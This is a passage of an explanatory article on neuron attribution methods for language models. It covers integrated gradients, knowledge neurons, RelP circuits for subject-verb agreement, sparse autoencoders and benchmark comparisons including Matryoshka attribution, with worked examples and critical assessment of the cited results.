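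Ablating the top-scored neurons is a more direct test, but the result depends on how many neurons are ablated together. In the earlier example of a sum capped at 1, if the two inputs are replaced by neurons, integrated gradients (IG) gives each neuron a score of ½. A researcher who ablated one neuron at a time would see no change in the output and conclude that the scores were wrong. Ablating both neurons together would lower the output by 1, which is the sum of their scores.

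Labels provide a different check because they come from the texts that activate a neuron, while the attribution score comes from the neuron's effect on one prediction. If a neuron with a high score for choosing "are" after "The parents" has the label "plural nouns", the label and the score support each other. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because the label may be wrong or the neuron may respond to several things. People who know the task can also connect many vague labels to it.

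Vast and colleagues say a weakness of neuron attribution is that it shows a neuron's importance but not its role. In their search models, they found attention heads (units that move information between words) that match query words with document words. These heads were also among the components with the highest attributions. This supports the idea that the models judge relevance partly by matching words, but the evidence is not fully independent because attributions helped identify the matching heads.

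### Knowledge neurons

In the best-known early attempt to combine these kinds of evidence, Dai and colleagues (2021) looked for neurons linked to particular facts in BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. For a fact such as the capital of Ireland, they used several prompts with the answer left out and applied IG to the hidden neurons, with zero activation as the baseline. They kept the neurons that scored highly on most of the prompts, since a neuron that matters for only one prompt may be responding to its wording. They called these "knowledge neurons" and reported that setting them to zero made the right answer less likely and doubling their activations made it more likely.

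Niu and colleagues argued in 2024 that the term "knowledge neurons" is too strong. The procedure used to find them also picked out neurons for grammatical patterns, such as the agreement between "this" or "these" and the noun that follows, which few people would call factual knowledge. Changing the neurons' activations shifted the model's output probabilities but often left its top answer unchanged.

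The ablations and the criticism are compatible. If turning off certain neurons makes "Dublin" less likely, those neurons help produce the word in that kind of sentence. To show that they store the fact, one would also have to show that turning them off affects predictions in other sentences that depend on it, such as a question about which country's parliament meets in Dublin, but not predictions about unrelated facts.

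### A circuit for subject–verb agreement

Many researchers now use attribution scores to choose a whole circuit, a small set of units that is supposed to account for a behaviour, and then test the circuit by ablation. Arora and colleagues did this for subject–verb agreement in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The task is to predict "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". Some sentences have another noun between the subject and its verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like". They used four sentence patterns, each with 300 pairs of sentences for computing the scores and 40 other pairs for testing.

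They measured the behaviour by m, the model's raw score for the correct verb minus its score for the other form. To build a circuit of k units, they took the k units with the highest attributions, counting the same neuron at different words as different units. They then replaced every unit outside the circuit with its average activation over a dataset and measured how much of the behaviour remained:

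circuit faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m with everything ablated) / (m of the full model − m with everything ablated)

Circuit completeness uses the same formula as circuit faithfulness, but with the circuit ablated and everything else intact. It is unrelated to the completeness axiom for attributions. An ideal circuit has a circuit faithfulness of 1 and a circuit completeness of 0. For example, suppose m is 4 for the full model and 0 with everything ablated. If m is 3.6 with only the circuit intact, circuit faithfulness is 0.9. If m is 1 with the circuit ablated, circuit completeness is 0.25, so the rest of the model can produce a quarter of the behaviour.

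The circuit's size depended heavily on which units Arora and colleagues scored. In each layer, a block called an MLP expands the incoming vector into the layer's neurons, applies a nonlinear function, and mixes the results into a shorter output vector. Earlier work scored the coordinates of this output vector. When they scored the neurons' activations instead, circuits of similar quality were about 100 times smaller. They found a similar result in Gemma 2, another family of language models.

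Their explanation is that the nonlinear step acts on each neuron separately, which encourages the network to use single neurons for single purposes. The output coordinates are not specialized in this way. A useful neuron adds a little to thousands of them, so a circuit made of output coordinates needs many units to reproduce that neuron's effect. The scores fit this account. A few neurons had much higher scores than the rest and were spread across the network's layers, whereas the top output coordinates were concentrated in the last two layers.

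With IG scores, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits made from sparse-autoencoder features, an alternative unit described below. RelP, a different attribution method, eliminated this difference. It needed only about 200 neurons, out of more than 450,000 at every word, for nearly perfect circuit faithfulness and completeness. RelP also did better than IG when the scores came from single sentences with a baseline of zero instead of matched pairs. These results are strong, but they cover one grammatical rule in sentences built from templates, with 40 test pairs per pattern, so it is unclear how the circuits would do on ordinary text.

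### How RelP works

RelP, short for relevance patching, adapts layer-wise relevance propagation to language models. It leaves the model's predictions alone and changes only the backward pass that computes the gradients:

1. Run the model on a sentence and save the activations.
2. Treat certain computed quantities as constants at their saved values. These are the attention weights, which determine how much each word draws on the others, and the divisor in each normalisation step, which rescales a vector to a standard size. The activation function SiLU(z) = z × σ(z) is treated in the same way, with σ(z) as the constant.
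3. Wherever the MLP multiplies two computed quantities, halve the gradient that passes back through the product.
4. Carry out one backward pass from m under these rules.
5. Multiply each neuron's altered gradient by the difference between its activation on this sentence and on the partner sentence. If there is no partner, multiply by the activation itself.

Halving the contributions stops attribution from doubling each time it passes back through an MLP. In Llama, a neuron's activation has the form s × g × u, where g and u are weighted sums of the layer's input and s is σ(g), treated as a constant. If g = 2 and u = 3, then s is about 0.88 and the activation is 5.28. The slope in g is s × u = 2.64, and multiplying it by g gives 5.28. The same calculation for u gives 5.28, so the two contributions add up to twice the activation. Halving them gives 2.64 each, which adds up to the correct total.

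Arora and colleagues conclude that RelP satisfies completeness without the many backward passes of IG. Their proof applies to a baseline of zero but not to pairs of sentences. For example, suppose g is 1 in both sentences, while u is 1 in the sentence being explained and 0 in its partner. The product g × u rises by 1, but RelP assigns only ½ × 1 × 1 = ½ to u and nothing to g, because g has not changed. The 200-neuron circuits were found using sentence pairs, so their success does not depend on completeness.

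It may seem odd that one altered backward pass did better than ten ordinary ones. A simplified normalisation step shows how this can happen:

f(x) = x / √(x² + 0.00001)

As x goes from 0 to 1, f rises from 0 to almost 1, but nearly all of the rise happens before x reaches 0.01. IG with ten evenly spaced steps misses this rise and gives about 0.001. RelP treats the square root as a constant, which is about 1 at the input, and gives almost exactly 1. With enough steps, IG would give the same result.

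This example exaggerates the problem, because the agreement experiments changed the neurons and not the whole vector entering the normalisation step. Arora and colleagues cite two general weaknesses of IG, its noisiness in deep networks and the error from using few steps. They could have separated the two by running IG with more steps, but did not.

One disadvantage of RelP is that it holds the attention weights fixed, so it gives a score of zero to any neuron whose only effect is to make a later layer attend to the subject of the sentence. This seems to have mattered little for subject-verb agreement, but it could matter a great deal on tasks where the model must first find the right word.

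### Whether the labels fit

Arora and colleagues also looked at the labels in a 500-unit circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars". The labels came from an earlier project, in which a language model wrote 20 descriptions of each neuron. Each neuron's label is the description from which a second model could best predict its activations.

The overall pattern makes sense. At the subject and the preposition after it, the top neurons were mostly in middle layers and responded to whether a noun was singular or plural. At the last word before the verb, the top neurons were in the final layers and responded to verb forms. One neuron in layer 17 fires on plural nouns in several languages.

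Many of the labels fit less well. The top neuron at the subject had a label about "podem", a Portuguese plural verb form meaning "they can". This label hinted at the neuron's role but was a poor description. The researchers identified it as a neuron for plural subjects in English only after reading the texts that activated it. Other labels near the top of the list mention chemical production and the word "Times". The researchers already knew what the circuit was for when they reread the examples, which could have influenced their interpretation. A fairer test would be to mix labels from high-scoring and low-scoring neurons and ask readers who don't know the scores to pick out the ones that belong to the circuit.

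A second experiment tested whether neurons' labels predicted the effects of changing them. The researchers asked a conversational version of Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires linking Dallas to Texas and Texas to Austin. From the 257 neurons RelP selected, they picked 23 with meaningful labels and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Scaling five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in ways that matched their labels. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Across 50 such questions, changing a single neuron in layer 23 switched most answers from the capital to the state.

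This is better evidence than reading labels, because the interventions had the effects expected from the labels. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons for their clear labels and chose a factor for each group, so the experiment shows that these neurons can control the answer. It gives little evidence about the other 234 neurons, which also had high attributions.

### The same behaviour from fewer neurons

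Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, followed the agreement circuit of Pythia-1b during training. They used RelP only to propose neurons and interventions to confirm them. They scored neurons on 400 pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", and tested them on 192 other pairs.

They used two measures, necessity and sufficiency. Necessity is the share of the model's preference for the correct verb that disappears when the neurons take their average activations. Sufficiency is the change in preference when the neurons take their activations from the partner sentence, as a share of the difference between the two sentences' preferences. Suppose the preference is 3 for "The key" and −3 for "The keys". If setting the neurons to their average activations reduces the preference from 3 to 1.2, necessity is 1.8/3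 = 60%. If using the partner's activations moves it from 3 to −0.6, sufficiency is 3.6/6 = 60%.

The researchers then counted how many of the top-ranked neurons at the subject were needed for both measures to reach 50%. The model had learned the task by step 2,000 of 143,000, when it was 99.0% accurate, and it finished training at 94.8%. The count fell from 42 neurons at step 8,000 to 21 at step 18,000, then rose to 41 at step 50,000. All 21 neurons were among the earlier 42. Of those 21, 20 were still in the circuit at step 50,000 and 18 at the end of training. The counts are estimates because the researchers tested only powers of two and interpolated.

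RelP consistently ranks the same neurons highly, which is evidence that its rankings are not accidental. The changing size of the circuit also shows that neuron scores can't be judged by the model's outputs alone, since two checkpoints that behave almost identically can use different numbers of neurons and different attention heads.

In the finished Pythia model, Yao and colleagues traced the main route for agreement to 18 neurons and one attention head. The same units also worked for other sentence patterns and for sentences from Wikipedia. This count isn't directly comparable with the 200 neurons in Llama, which reproduced nearly all of the effect. The threshold for counting neurons in Pythia was only 50%, so a large part of the effect could take other routes.

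### Are neurons the right units?

Both studies assume that single neurons are sensible units. A long-standing objection is that a network may represent a concept as a pattern over many neurons, and each neuron may take part in many patterns. Suppose a plural noun adds 1 to both y₁ and y₂, while a past-tense verb adds 1 to y₁ and subtracts 1 from y₂. Both neurons change with both concepts, but the average (y₁ + y₂)/2 is 1 for a plural and 0 for the past tense, so it is a better unit than either neuron. Attribution to neurons would divide the credit for plurality between y₁ and y₂ and hide the simpler explanation in terms of their average.

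Researchers look for such combinations in several ways. One is to compute principal components, the directions in which a layer's activations vary most. The most popular method for language models is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large collection. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one concept.

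The small neuron circuits are good evidence against the strongest form of this objection, because no set of 200 neurons could control agreement almost completely if plurality were spread evenly over all of them. With RelP, neuron circuits were about as small as circuits made from sparse-autoencoder features. In the smaller Gemma model, using an autoencoder with about four times as many features did not make the circuits noticeably smaller.

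Neurons also have the practical advantage of being part of the model. An autoencoder reproduces activations only approximately, so Arora and colleagues had to let the circuit include its error as an extra unit. When a feature circuit needs that unit, part of the explanation is uninterpreted. Obtaining the features also takes additional training, and the autoencoder for one version of a model may not suit the next.

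Still, a small circuit does not show that each neuron has one meaning. The sentence pairs in these experiments differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. A neuron like y₁, which responds to plurals and to the past tense, would seem to respond only to plurals, because the tense never varies. The authors also acknowledge that 200 neurons are too many for a person to understand one by one, though they may be a tiny fraction of the model.

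### Comparing attribution methods on a benchmark

A single task is not enough to determine which attribution method is best. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, published in 2025, covers 12 combinations of a model and a task, including arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and choosing the right name to complete a sentence. Its units are larger than neurons, and are either nodes (attention heads and whole MLP blocks) or edges (the connections between nodes). A method ranks the units, and the benchmark tests circuits that keep between 0.1% and 100% of them. Units left out of a circuit take their activations from a partner input.

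The main score, CPR, is the area under the curve of circuit faithfulness against the share of units kept. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), a separate paper by the same first author, points out two flaws in CPR.

The area under the faithfulness curve has two flaws. First, faithfulness has no upper limit, so a circuit that leaves out the units working against the right answer can favor that answer more strongly than the full model does. Second, large circuits account for most of the area. Circuits with at most 10% of the units cover only a tenth of the curve's width, although small circuits are the ones people hope to understand.

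A perfect method, whose circuits have a faithfulness of 1 at every size, has a CPR of about 1. Another method might produce circuits with a faithfulness of 0 up to 10% of the units, 3 at 20% and 50%, and 1 for the full model. Its small circuits are useless and its large ones exaggerate the behaviour, yet its CPR is 2.05. CMD, a related score in the benchmark, avoids rewarding this exaggeration because it measures the distance from a faithfulness of 1, so lower is better.

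*Matryoshka Attribution* therefore adds a score called compactness, which is how often the circuit still ranks the right answer above the partner's, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. The step from 0.1% to 1% of the units then counts as much as the step from 10% to 100%.

### Learning the ranking

The same paper proposes to learn the ranking by training instead of calculating it from gradients at fixed points. Each unit has a score, which starts at zero. Each training step then does the following:

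1. Pick a random number k of units to keep.
2. Convert the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k.
3. Run the model with each unit's activation mixed from two sources, using the weight for its own computation and the remainder for the partner input's activation.
4. Adjust the scores to strengthen the model's preference for the right answer.

Three units with scores of 2, 0 and −2 get weights of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 for k = 1, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 for k = 2. Every weight rises as k grows, so the smaller selections fit inside the larger ones, like the Russian dolls in the method's name.

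The method is closely related to IG. After one step of plain gradient descent, the expected scores match IG scores that weight the middle of the path more than the ends, minus their average over all units. Further steps move away from IG because they measure each unit's effect while other units are partly switched off. This lets training account for units that duplicate or oppose one another. The learned scores no longer add up to anything meaningful, so the method loses completeness. The authors see this as a way around the impossibility theorem for complete and linear methods.

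The table compares the learned ranking with other methods. DBM is an older way to learn which units to keep. AttnLRP resembles RelP but also passes credit through the attention weights. The node columns average the benchmark's 12 combinations on validation data. The neuron columns are averages calculated here from the paper's test results on eight agreement and arithmetic tasks in Llama.

| Method | CPR, nodes | Compactness, nodes | CPR, neurons | Compactness, neurons |
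|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × difference | 0.46 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 0.48 |
| RelP | 0.72 | 0.26 | not tested | not tested |
| IG, 10 steps | 1.30 | 0.47 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| Expected gradients | 1.31 | 0.46 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 | 0.43 | 1.6 | 0.54 |
| DBM | 1.48 | 0.31 | 4.8 | 0.25 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 | 6.2 | 0.56 |

The learned ranking scored far higher on CPR than every other method's average, and it beat expected gradients (EG) on the nodes in all 12 combinations on the test data. The gain comes from the repeated training steps, since a version that collected the same gradients without updating the scores reached only 1.33 on the nodes.

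Part of the lead, however, comes from training the method to maximise the preference for the right answer over random circuit sizes, which is almost exactly what CPR measures, including the exaggeration. By compactness, the learned ranking is barely ahead of EG on nodes, slightly behind it on neurons and clearly behind it on edges (0.83 against 0.94). Choosing small values of k more often during training raises its compactness on neurons to about 0.62, but lowers CPR to 3.9. Someone looking for a small circuit would therefore lose little by using EG, which needs no tuning.

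The results for RelP are harder to reconcile with its success on agreement. Arora and colleagues describe it as the best attribution method on this benchmark, based on CMD for the edges of Llama. In their figures, however, it ties at 0.08 with a method that uses one ordinary gradient, and the ordinary gradient is slightly better on the unrounded averages. On nodes, RelP does much worse than EG, even on the Llama tasks alone (0.80 against 1.22 in CPR).

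The constant attention weights are a likely reason. Letting gradients pass through them raised RelP's node average from 0.72 to 0.85, and AttnLRP, which applies a halving rule to them, reached 1.32. RelP may still be the better choice for neurons in agreement circuits, but it isn't necessarily better in general.

The benchmark also shows the limits of ablating one unit at a time. Replacing each node's activation separately and ranking nodes by the effect gave an average CPR of 1.15, below EG's 1.31, although it took tens of thousands of runs per task. Each measured effect is exact, but when several units serve the same function, their individual effects do not sum to their joint effect. The ranking was still broadly similar to those from EG, AttnLRP and the learned methods. The weaker gradient methods ranked attention heads similarly to these methods and differed mainly on MLP blocks.

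### What the benchmark says about expected gradients

EG matched ten-step IG with a tenth of the backward passes. Increasing IG to 30 steps did not help (CPR of 1.29 on the nodes), but using only five steps reduced the CPR to 0.82. Five evenly spaced points repeat the same error for every example. On the one-ReLU network, they always give 0.8 instead of 1. Random positions give a different error each time, and these errors tend to cancel when averaged over hundreds of examples.

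This supports EG's sampling method, but not its other main idea, the reference distribution. *Matryoshka Attribution* changes EG so that each input has a single baseline, its partner in the dataset. Each draw still takes one gradient at a random point on the line, but multiplies it by the unit's total change between the two inputs. With more draws, the result approaches the average over pairs of the IG-inputs scores described in the previous section. The test therefore compares two ways of estimating the same quantity.

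A partner input suits this benchmark because the ablated units also take their activations from it. A reference distribution would matter more for behaviour with no obvious partner input, such as a model's tone or its tendency to refuse requests. To test EG on such behaviour, researchers would have to draw baselines from ordinary text and replace the ablated units' activations with those from other ordinary text, so that the scores and the ablations used the same comparison.
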